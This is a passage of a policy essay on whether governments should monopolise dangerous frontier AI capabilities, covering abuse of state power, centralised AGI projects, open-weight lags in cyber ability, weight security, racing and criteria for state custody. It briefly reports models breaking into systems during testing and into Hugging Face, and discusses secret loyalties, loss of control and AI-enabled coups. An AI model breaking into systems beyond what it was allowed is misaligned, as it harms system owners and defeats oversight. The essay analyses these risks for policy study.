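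Patel argues more generally that AI safety terms like "catastrophic risk", "autonomy risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that a power-hungry leader could make them mean anything. Officials could call a model manipulative for criticising the administration's tariffs, or an autonomy risk for refusing to help prosecute political enemies. These examples are invented, but the Pentagon did threaten Anthropic with two laws that Congress had passed for quite different purposes.

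In a June 2026 commentary for the R Street Institute, Adam Thierer finds similar behaviour in older industries. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, threatened their licences over coverage of the Iran war and jokes about President Trump. The administration also used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Favouritism can also develop without bad intentions. Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the board that set American air fares in the 1970s, thought regulators gradually come to equate the public's interest with that of the companies they supervise. He decided the board was beyond repair and helped abolish it.

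In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) object to the government being a company's regulator, customer and shareholder at once. A president could then push the company towards political goals and describe this as protecting the public's investment. They also ask whether a government stake could give agencies a new way to get users' data. They write for the Cato Institute, which, like R Street, favours free markets and would probably oppose public ownership of most industries. Their conclusion is therefore unsurprising, but the examples from broadcasting and steel are real.

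Those examples also count against weaker forms of state control. The government did not own Anthropic or the broadcasters, so it can evidently punish companies through contracts and licences alone. A law that let officials block dangerous models would give it another way to do so. Patel accepts this, and thinks Anthropic has been naive to ask for regulation. He admits that some regulation may be inevitable, but says he doesn't know how to design any that would not tempt a government to abuse it. Amodei proposes limiting the blocking power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and adding protections against political favouritism.

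A monopoly would still make misuse harder to correct. Anthropic had the money and legal standing to sue the government, and won most of one case. A government laboratory generally can't sue over an order. Its director can resign, but the president can then appoint someone more willing to carry it out.

### One Western project or several?

In a note it calls rough, Forethought also weighs the concentration of power against the benefits of centralization. It compares a future in which one project, closely tied to the US government, develops AGI for the whole West with one in which several projects do. Its "current best guess" is that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, because of the power it would concentrate. But it calls the question very uncertain and concedes quite a lot.

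A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, though Forethought thinks the benefit may be modest. Governments could slow the companies through regulation, and competition also gives companies reasons to check one another's systems and publish safety research.

A state monopoly could ease the race with China or intensify it. Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead, giving the United States time to pause when its systems become dangerous. But China might respond with its own central project, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. American politicians who had justified the project as a race might also find it hard to stop.

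Forethought expects the weights of a single, well-protected project to be harder to steal but more attractive to thieves. It sees no obvious reason why the US government could not protect several projects, though it says its authors are not security experts.

Its conclusion depends heavily on how likely different disasters are. It puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, while noting that many people's estimates are higher. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher, or who expects stolen models to spread weapons that could end civilization, could use the same reasoning to favour a single project. Events in 2026 have strengthened both sides. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the political danger look more realistic, while the break-ins by models during testing make it harder to assume that several competing companies will be careful enough.

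Forethought argues that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. It is responding to people who consider the debate pointless because they expect rising costs to leave room for only one project. It also thinks that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In one of its better versions of centralization, the central project would only train the basic models and test their safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

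### Could a state bind its own project?

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers the most detailed plan for making such a project safer, though it takes no position on whether centralization is a good idea. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what models are allowed to do. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, and both the leaders and the technical staff could order an emergency pause. Employees could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve them. The project would also prepare for an attempt by its own people to seize power.

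These measures would make abuse harder, especially early on. For example, an engineer who found a secret loyalty in a model would have somewhere to report it. But the board would need real independence. If the president could dismiss its members at will, it would do little to stop a president who was determined to abuse the system. Forethought asks what would make a project obey such checks once it became enormously powerful. It points out that a company has to keep selling useful services to survive, whereas a government can reverse a policy of sharing access whenever it likes.

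Courts and legislatures have restrained other powerful agencies, as the end of the NSA's phone records programme shows. But they rely on officials to carry out their decisions and on outsiders to tell them what agencies are doing. They can depend less on officials as AI takes over officials' work, and less on outsiders as fewer of them understand the technology. The usual safeguards might therefore work well for a state project with today's models but much less well for one whose systems could replace most of the civil service.

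Dividing command seems more robust than concentrating it. The army, the police and the courts could each use models trained by separate teams, so that nobody could corrupt all of them at once. A state can divide control of nuclear weapons by requiring two people to turn two keys, but a general-purpose model has too many everyday uses for that, so the state would have to build several independent systems. It could still keep private companies out, but it would lose much of the efficiency that made a single project attractive.

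*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes that countries share control through a partnership between companies and a group of allied governments, led by the United States. It does so because it agrees that a national project could undermine democracy, but also argues that companies lack the legitimacy to make decisions affecting all of humanity. Allies with a veto could stop a president from using the project for a coup. They might be less help against surveillance, because the Snowden documents also showed that American and British intelligence agencies cooperated closely to collect private communications.

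### Amodei's limits on governments and companies

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that AI will soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and that each needs checks on its power. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since a state monopoly would take away Anthropic's main business. But he also accepts limits on companies. He would let the government block dangerous models, and he wants AI companies to have more internal separation of power than other businesses, with Anthropic's own trust as a first example.

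His first limit on the state concerns weapons. Any fully autonomous weapon, and any system that directs such weapons, should answer to courts, legislation and senior human commanders rather than simply obey orders. A court or legal panel might control an off switch, or engineers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate oversight and respond to it. Generals would worry that an enemy could find the off switch, and if the executive's own engineers maintained it, it might not work when a judge needed it. Even so, the proposal directly addresses the danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, because it tries to restore the possibility of refusal that human soldiers provide.

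Amodei would also ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, including by the police. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 already restricts the use of the US armed forces for law enforcement. But the Insurrection Act lets the president send in troops in some emergencies, and the president largely decides what counts as one. A similar exception would weaken a ban on autonomous weapons most in the situation the ban was meant for.

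Finally, he wants Congress to close the loophole that lets agencies buy data in bulk and analyse it for domestic surveillance and law enforcement. This is his easiest proposal to defend on present evidence, since agencies already buy such data and current models can analyse it. It would also turn one of the limits Anthropic had tried to set by contract into a law passed by elected representatives. The law would cover every supplier's models and any the government built itself, whereas the contract applied only to Claude.

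## Could a state monopoly be built and kept?

Both the hopes and the fears about a state monopoly assume that a government could get one and keep it. The government would have to prevent anyone else from having equally good models, find people able to build the best ones, and protect the weights from theft. Meanwhile, rival states would react.

### How long until anyone can download it?

An American monopoly on some capability would end when a developer beyond the reach of American law published a model that had it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay for general ability, using an index that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between a publicly available closed model first matching its score and its own weights becoming public. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after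 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a ban on publishing American weights would not have kept this level of ability scarce for any longer.

Cyber ability seems to spread more slowly than general ability. In October 2026 the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, it matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

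Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cyber tests on an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts each, the model did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On the 32-step attack on a simulated company, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence, partly because a model can stall there through poor planning rather than poor hacking. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag appears to be shrinking.

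CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, found the opposite pattern in the same model. It judged GLM-5.2 similar to a February 2026 model in cyber ability but only to a December 2025 model overall. Cyber ability therefore does not always take the longest to spread.

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the gap at four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may better reflect real work. The choice of model matters too. Kimi K3 scored close to the frontier on popular benchmarks, but British testers found its cyber skills far behind. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests its makers may have relied on distillation,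 which can copy a stronger model's answers without all of its underlying skill.

For cyber, about half a year is a reasonable planning figure. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety firm, arrived at 5.7 months.

A real monopoly could last longer than that. Nobody can distil a model they can't access, and today's lags come from a market in which companies sell their best models to almost anyone. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score in private before they release anything. Many people who can download a large model lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts the Kimi K3 file at about 1.56 terabytes, and the recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips.

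Cost may not hold attackers back much, though. In November 2026, the testing company Vals had AI models try to break into simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model with public weights met 73% of the objectives for $2 to $3 of computing per attempt, and a restricted OpenAI model met 81% for $17 to $46, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The restricted model's lead was clearer on the harder network, where it met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21.

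In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concluded that nobody could still confine offensive cyber ability to well-meaning users. "Moot" seems too strong. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself, did not appear until August, so software makers had those months to work on repairs. These dates come from *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which was written for Anthropic. The company had reason to defend its own restrictions, but the dates are easy to check.

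Whether a few months is enough depends on what needs repairing. In early December 2026, after recent advances in cryptography, US agencies and eight large technology companies urged everyone to move quickly to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some new AI capabilities could be terrifying if American closed models did not have a large lead. But replacing encryption throughout the economy normally takes years, so a six-month lead would only be long enough to begin the work.

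### What would six months buy?

The best evidence on what defenders lose without a frontier model comes from Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to some firms and not others. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compares 13 large American organizations that got it early with Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. The organizations with access each disclosed about 36 more flaws per month than the comparison predicted, and took no longer to fix them. Disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms, but rose only about 40% relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, according to a summary that Mediafax quotes for the second figure.

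Mosk also finds that the share of flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the maker disclosed them fell by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms. The share fell mainly because the total number of disclosed flaws grew, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Perhaps attackers would not have found most of the extra flaws soon anyway.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that. Suppose a state reserves a flaw-finding model and an equally good open-weight model appears six months later. Without the monopoly, criminals would have used the model to commit 100 more break-ins a month, even with defenders using it too, so the monopoly prevents 600 over the six months. But each of the 13 organizations also misses 36 flaws a month that it would have found and repaired with the model. When the open-weight model appears, about 2,800 flaws (13 × 36 × 6) are still open.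 If criminals exploit 1% of them before defenders catch up, and each exploited flaw leads to 20 break-ins, the delay causes about 560 break-ins. The 36 is Mosk's estimate, and the other rates are invented.

| What changes | Break-ins prevented | Break-ins through unrepaired flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 560 |
| Criminals exploit 2% of the open flaws | 600 | 1,120 |
| Criminals exploit 0.5% of them | 600 | 280 |
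| The monopoly lasts 12 months | 1,200 | 1,120 |
| Criminals steal a copy after two months, and defenders wait all six | 200 | 560 |

Doubling the length of the monopoly barely affects the comparison, because both totals double. The result depends on the share of open flaws that criminals exploit, and the break-even point is just under 1.1%. That share in turn depends on how quickly defenders can work through the backlog once they have the model, and they may be short of people. Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the specialists who respond to break-ins were already strained during the wave of serious flaws in October 2026.

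The calculation also understates the case for the monopoly by treating a repaired flaw as harmless. Attackers can learn from a patch, as they did with WordPress. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned these into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. If criminals could have used published repairs to exploit half of the flaws in the example anyway, repairing them earlier would have prevented only about 280 break-ins, and the monopoly would come out well ahead.

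The last row of the table is the worst case for a monopoly, because criminals have the model and defenders don't. Something a little like this happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. An executive quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* said the company used open models to defend itself because it could not get access to good enough closed ones.

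Counting break-ins also ignores how much harm each one does. A monopoly that prevented one attack on a power grid might be worthwhile even if it allowed hundreds of thefts. The calculation would also differ for biology. Virologists have no backlog of thousands of flaws that a model could help them repair before the monopoly ended, so the harm from delay would be mostly lost medical research.

### Could the government staff a laboratory?

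The economist Tyler Cowen argued in March 2026 that a nationalized AI laboratory would struggle because the government could not attract the talent, match the pay or buy what it needed quickly enough. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year, while Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million in 2025.

Citizenship requirements may be as hard a problem as pay. Security clearances generally require American citizenship, and the field depends heavily on immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, about as many of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China as in the United States. A government laboratory could make exceptions, as the Manhattan Project did for refugees from Europe, but each exception would worry security officials.

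Government procurement is slow too. The US government announced its El Capitan supercomputer in 2019, and it went into full service around the end of 2024. In 2024, xAI got its first 100,000 chips running in Memphis in about four months. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because El Capitan's builders had to wait for chips that did not exist when they signed the contract. Even so, a laboratory that took years to buy hardware would fall behind within one generation of models.

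Supporters of a state project can reply that contractors could run it, as they run Sandia and Los Alamos. Contractors' employees are not civil servants, so federal salary scales don't apply to them. The government caps the pay it will reimburse at well under $1 million a year per person, but the law allows exceptions for scientists and engineers with scarce skills. The Manhattan Project relied on contractors such as the chemical company DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

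DuPont's scientists had no rival employer offering them shares in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and their country was at war. To get a similar result now, the government would probably have to hire an existing AI company more or less whole. That would solve the recruitment problem at first, but perhaps not for long. If the company could no longer sell its best models, its shares would lose much of their appeal, and researchers could leave for a competitor or another country. Cowen's argument is therefore stronger against a laboratory staffed by civil servants than against a contractor, and strongest against a ban on selling the results.

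The difficulty of hiring top researchers would matter less if AI learned to do most AI research. A government would then need fewer of them and more chips, and it could start with a copy of a good model. But researchers are also a check on the laboratory. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. A state laboratory might fall behind its rivals if it depended on people who could object in this way. If it could do without them, fewer insiders would be there to refuse to take part in a coup or to expose illegal surveillance.

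### Would the state guard the weights better?

RAND, a research organization that often works for the US government, grades security by the attackers it can stop. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues define five levels:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professionals looking for an easy target.
- Level 3 stops criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
- Level 4 stops the ordinary operations of leading intelligence services.
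- Level 5 stops those services' top-priority operations, which might involve a thousand experts and a billion dollars over several years.

Nevo and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet reach level 5 for a frontier model, and that companies would probably need help from security agencies to get there. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its standard expressly excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that targeted the company from the threats it covered. That puts the company at roughly level 3. A company at that level might protect a model from criminals but should expect to lose it to a determined foreign government.

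Nobody seems to have published a similar rating of a government AI site. The NSA lost its hacking tools despite having guarded buildings, background checks and its own spies, so a government facility would not necessarily start at level 5.

Much of the state's security advantage would come from having few users. A model that serves a few hundred officials in one building can stay off the internet, while a company's commercial models cannot. But a company could also isolate a model it decided not to sell, and a state would have to reconnect its model to the outside world if it let hospitals and software makers use it. Who may use the model probably affects its security at least as much as who owns it.

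A state or a company could slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data leaves the building, because the weights are a very large file. A thief copying a file the size of Kimi K3 through a connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second would need about 180 days. By then an open-weight model might be nearly as good. An employee who can reach the machines could still carry the file out on a disk, so either owner would also need to stop anyone from entering the server rooms alone.

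Training methods are harder to protect than weights, because a researcher can remember them. A rival that learned an important method could build its own model without stealing any weights. A state could classify the methods and restrict its staff from changing jobs, which a private company mostly cannot do. This might keep the methods secret for longer, but it would make recruitment even harder.

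### Would a national project provoke a race?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a national race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But if China's leaders understand it, they would have reason to speed up their own work, sabotage American data centres or even start a war before the American project was finished. Racing would also leave less time to make the systems controllable, and the winning government might gain too much power over its own citizens.

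Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In an invented example, each government scores 4 points if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above one half. Publicly announcing a national project would lower the rival's estimate of the chance that the announcing government will hold back, and could start the race that the project was meant to win.

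The conclusion depends on the score for racing alone. If it rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 1 + 4*p*, and it is better to race than to hold back, whatever the rival does. The game is then the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not be enough to escape it. A reader who thinks the winner of a race would probably lose control of its own AI should choose 3, while one who is confident the winner would keep control should choose 5. So people disagree about a national project partly because they disagree about how hard superintelligence would be to control.

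Others argue that a national project cannot provoke a race that is already under way, and that if the United States held back alone, China would take the lead. Aschenbrenner expected China to make an all-out effort, helped by stolen American research, whether or not the United States organized its own. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first.

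The two countries clearly compete commercially and militarily, but a race can be more or less intense. China has mostly encouraged its laboratories to publish their models' weights, which it would presumably not do if it regarded those models as decisive weapons. So it does not seem to have been racing in Aschenbrenner's sense, at least with those models. It could still have secret military work that looks quite different.

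The original Manhattan Project shows how a state can misjudge a rival's progress. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied investigators had captured papers showing that Germany was far from building one, but the project continued. The Soviet Union, which had started only a small programme during the war, made its own bomb a top priority after Hiroshima.

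A government that reserved only one cyber model would alarm rivals less than one that set out to build superintelligence first, though rivals might find it hard to tell the difference from outside. Beijing might respond to an alarming American project by stopping Chinese companies from publishing their model weights. Criminals and the many defenders who rely on open models would then have to wait longer for good ones.

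## By what criteria should the line be drawn?

A government that wants to reserve some AI capabilities for itself needs criteria for choosing them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions, including which dangerous capabilities the government will want to control alone. But a government can want to control a capability without being justified in doing so. Existing tests come from procurement law, AI companies and forecasts of American politics, and each covers only part of the problem.

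### Tests already in use

US agencies may not hand "inherently governmental" work to contractors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, a statute defines this as work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must do it, and a 2011 policy letter kept that definition and added two tests. Under the first, work qualifies if by its nature it exercises sovereign power, such as arresting people or sentencing them to prison. Under the second, work qualifies if it involves too much discretion, meaning that whoever does it commits the government to one of several courses of action and neither existing rules nor a supervising official limits the choice. A contractor may therefore draft policy options but may not choose one.

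Under these tests, choosing a foreign network to attack and approving the attack are almost certainly work for officials, while writing the attack software is not. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (March 2026) advised companies hoping for such contracts to watch how officials interpreted this limit. AI agents make the limit harder to apply, because an agent attacking a network repeatedly decides what to do next without asking anyone. On armed guards, the policy letter says that security work in a dangerous place may have to stay with the government if the responsible official cannot foresee events well enough to specify acceptable conduct. By the same reasoning, a contractor should not run an attack agent if no official can say in advance what the agent may do. But an official running the agent would have the same difficulty, so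 this is also a reason to restrict the agent itself.

The doctrine governs what the government may delegate to contractors. It does not cover what companies do for their own customers, so it cannot settle whether an AI company may sell a model that finds software flaws.

Amodei's comparisons with aircraft and nuclear material amount to a criterion with two stages. In the first, a model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to pass tests run by a government agency or by private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects. The second would begin when the most powerful systems threaten humanity as a whole, not just public safety. He thinks this may happen fairly soon but does not want to legislate for it yet.

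He does not say what measurement would show that the second, nuclear stage had begun. This is a serious gap for anyone deciding whether the state should hold the weights. An aviation regulator grounds a dangerous aircraft but leaves it with its owner, so the question of state custody arises only in the nuclear stage.

AI developers have their own thresholds, including Anthropic's two for chemical and biological weapons. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too. The Cairo Review argues that a company that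 withholds a model as too dangerous has already conceded the central premise of state control. But the company has accepted only that the public should not have unrestricted access, and it can still believe that it would guard the model better than a government.

The Cairo Review also names four triggers that could lead Washington to take more control:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in cyber operations, biology, automated research or strategic planning, especially if its developer admits that it is unsafe to release.
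- Regulators lose visibility, for example by learning about a major training run too late.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access and the power to override the developer.
- A geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, appears to threaten the American lead.

The essay presents these as a plausible prediction, but most of them are weak justifications for state custody. Only the capability threshold concerns how dangerous the model is. Officials who learn about training runs too late need a reporting law. An army that depends on one supplier can find a second or keep its own copy of a model. A Chinese breakthrough might make American officials want control without making them better at exercising it.

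### Eight criteria

A fuller test has to cover how dangerous the capability is, whether control would work, and whether the state is suited to hold it. The list below combines five criteria from named sources with three generalized from earlier cases.

1. Size and irreversibility of the harm. How many people could one misuse hurt, and could anyone undo it? Amodei's distinction between a threat to public safety and a threat to humanity depends on this.
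2. Offence-defence balance. Does the capability help attackers more than defenders, and how quickly can defenders respond? Amodei raises this about biology, and Barnett and Scher think biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against.
3. Extent of legitimate private use. How many people outside government need the capability, and how badly? The National Academies panel weighed encryption this way in 1996.
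4. Separability. Can a developer remove the capability, or lock it away, without ruining the rest of the model? This is a synthesis, prompted by the order that took all of Fable 5 offline.
5. Excludability. Can the state keep others from having the capability, and for how long? Khanna used this point against the nuclear analogy.
6. Lawful possession. May the state itself hold the capability, and for what purposes? This is a synthesis, prompted by the Biological Weapons Convention.
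7. Checks on the state. Who could refuse, inspect or stop an abusive use? Amodei raises this when he argues that neither governments nor companies can safely have AI entirely to themselves.
8. Competence of the state. Can officials judge whether a model has the capability, and can they guard it? This is a synthesis, prompted by the hacking tools the NSA lost and the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards.

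Large potential harm, weak defences and little private use are reasons to limit private access to a capability, but a licence or a ban could also limit access. Advocates of state custody must also show that the state can prevent others from obtaining the capability, may lawfully hold it, would face real checks and could manage it well.

### Can a developer take the dangerous part out?

If developers could remove a dangerous skill cleanly, the state could hold the skill and leave the general model with the company. Developers have tried leaving data out of training, adding safeguards and offering separate versions of one model.

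The Chinese company Moonshot published unusually clear evidence about leaving data out of training when it announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company found its model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success. For the version it planned to publish, the company removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

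Moonshot then used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel to test versions trained with and without that material. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to build an attack that could run any code. The version trained on everything solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81% and the older Kimi K3 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

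The removal erased only about a sixth of the model's improvement since K3. It also doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter to an attacker with a single target but would hardly affect a criminal gang with a thousand possible targets.

More thorough filtering might work better. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept what K3 had already learned about hacking. Filtering might also have reduced the ability to find flaws by more or less than the test results suggest, because the hint spared the models much of that work. But no filter can remove the general programming skill that hacking relies on.

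Filtering seems more promising for biology, because the dangerous material is a smaller and more specialized body of text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and his colleagues trained models from scratch without documents related to biological threats. The models knew much less about such threats, performed about as well on other subjects, and resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. But they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. They were also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger model might work out more of what it had never read.

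Safeguards don't remove a dangerous capability from a model's weights, so they are much less effective for open-weight models than for models that run on a company's own servers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

Separate versions let a developer serve different customers, as Anthropic does with Fable and the less restricted Mythos. But if the versions differ only in their safeguards, anyone who steals the weights of one has the abilities of both. To make the abilities themselves differ, a developer could train a general model on filtered data, then train a copy on the sensitive material and give only that copy to the state. This could work for data on dangerous pathogens, but the Kimi result suggests it would work badly for hacking.

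In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Cloud and his colleagues steered what a model learned about a chosen subject into one part of the network, which engineers could later delete. If this worked on frontier models, a company could keep the general part while the state held the part with the dangerous capability. But they tested it on small models, and hacking may overlap too much with ordinary programming to be confined to one part.

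### The criteria applied to four cases

The table distinguishes two uses of AI in cyber operations and two in biology. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence for each use, and some could change as models improve.

| Criterion | Finding flaws for repair | Running autonomous intrusions | Helping with ordinary virology | Designing a more dangerous pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and irreversibility of harm | Moderate, and a patch can end it | Large, but victims can usually rebuild | Small in itself, though some skills carry over to weapons | Possibly millions of deaths |
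| Offence-defence balance | Helps defenders if they install patches quickly | Helps attackers against neglected networks | Mixed, since it also speeds up vaccines | Strongly favours attackers |
| Legitimate private use | Very wide | Narrow, mainly tests with the owner's consent | Wide, in medicine and teaching | Very narrow |
| Separability | Poor | Poor in the weights, better through checks on consent | Poor | Fair, if data filtering works on large models |
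| Excludability | Probably months | Probably months | Low, since much of it is in textbooks | Uncertain, since design tools can be small |
| Lawful possession by the state | Yes | Yes, within limits on its use | Yes | Only for peaceful purposes, including defence |
| Checks on the state | Weak, since agencies can keep flaws secret | Weak, since operations are secret | Fairly strong in open research | Very weak, since the treaty has no inspectors |
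| Competence of the state | Can test models but cannot repair everything | Experienced, but has lost its own tools | No clear advantage over universities | Knows about weapons programmes, but insiders are a risk |

Finding flaws in order to repair them is the easiest case, because almost every criterion except the state's legal right to do this work counts against a state monopoly. The criteria give much the same result for ordinary virology, although its overlap with weapons work is a reason to vet some users.

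The state can reserve the right to use AI to break into computer systems autonomously without the owner's consent. But it will struggle to keep the capability to itself, because any model that can break in with consent can also do so without it.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware but only restrict exports of tools for discovering vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The controls cover exports, not private ownership at home, but they treat tools with many defensive uses more leniently than tools with few. Officials will find this distinction hard to apply to a general-purpose model that can both generate malware and discover vulnerabilities.

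Pathogen design is the most difficult case. It could do the most harm and private actors need it least, so the case for keeping it out of private hands is strongest. But the state's own right to hold it is also the most limited, and outsiders would be least likely to notice abuse.

### When the criteria conflict

Adding up the rows of the table would be misleading because some criteria multiply the others. For example, reserving a capability for the state prevents no harm, however large, if everyone else can get the same tool.

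Suppose, with invented figures, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI-assisted pathogen attack that would kill 10 million people, or an average of 10,000 deaths a year. If reserving pathogen design to the state prevented a fifth of these attacks, it would save an average of 2,000 lives a year. It would still be worthwhile if it also slowed vaccine research enough to cause 500 deaths a year. But if similar tools spread so widely that the restriction prevented only 4% of attacks, it would save only 400 lives a year and do more harm than good. A careless state laboratory could also undo the benefit if it added a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an equally deadly release, which would cause another 2,000 deaths a year on average.

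People who agreed on all these figures could still draw the line in different places. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome would accept large losses in medicine to make a pandemic slightly less likely. Because filters struggle to tell dangerous virology from ordinary virology, that person would probably restrict much of the ordinary work too. Someone who gives more weight to today's patients would leave virology with hospitals and companies and restrict only a few kinds of pathogen design.

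Fear of the state affects where people draw the line on autonomous intrusion more than on any other capability. Someone worried mainly about criminals might want intelligence agencies to hold the best attack models. But the same models could break into the phones of journalists and opposition politicians, so someone worried mainly about repression might refuse to let the state hold them until courts could inspect how it used them.

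Lawful possession works better as a strict requirement than as one factor to be weighed against others. A government should not be able to justify an offensive biological weapons programme by pointing out that its laboratory is secure. The other criteria require judgement, although a government could reasonably refuse to hold certain capabilities without independent inspection.

State competence often conflicts with checks on the state. Intelligence officials may know better than anyone how a real attacker would use a model, but they can use that knowledge fully only if their tests stay secret. The more the tests rely on classified evidence, the harder it is for a company or a court to challenge the result.

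### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold?

Measuring what a model can do is a technical task that several organizations could repeat, and it is separate from deciding how much risk is acceptable. A test can show that a model takes over a simulated network in six of ten attempts, but engineers have no special authority to say whether six is too many. Cordelli's argument about unauthorized discretion is a reason to leave that decision to a public body.

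Different tests of the same model can give different results. Kimi K3 achieved full control in a third of the tasks on Moonshot's own test, where it received a hint. British and American government testers found that it achieved full control in none of the tasks on a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs website code in Chrome, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. Both results can be right, because the targets and the help differed. But a law that restricted any model able to "develop working exploits" would have covered K3 based on the first test and perhaps not based on the second.

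The same evaluation shows that governments can judge a capability quickly when they have access. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British AI Security Institute and CAISI published their joint assessment a week later. Assessing biological capabilities would take longer, because the most informative tests involve people working in laboratories.

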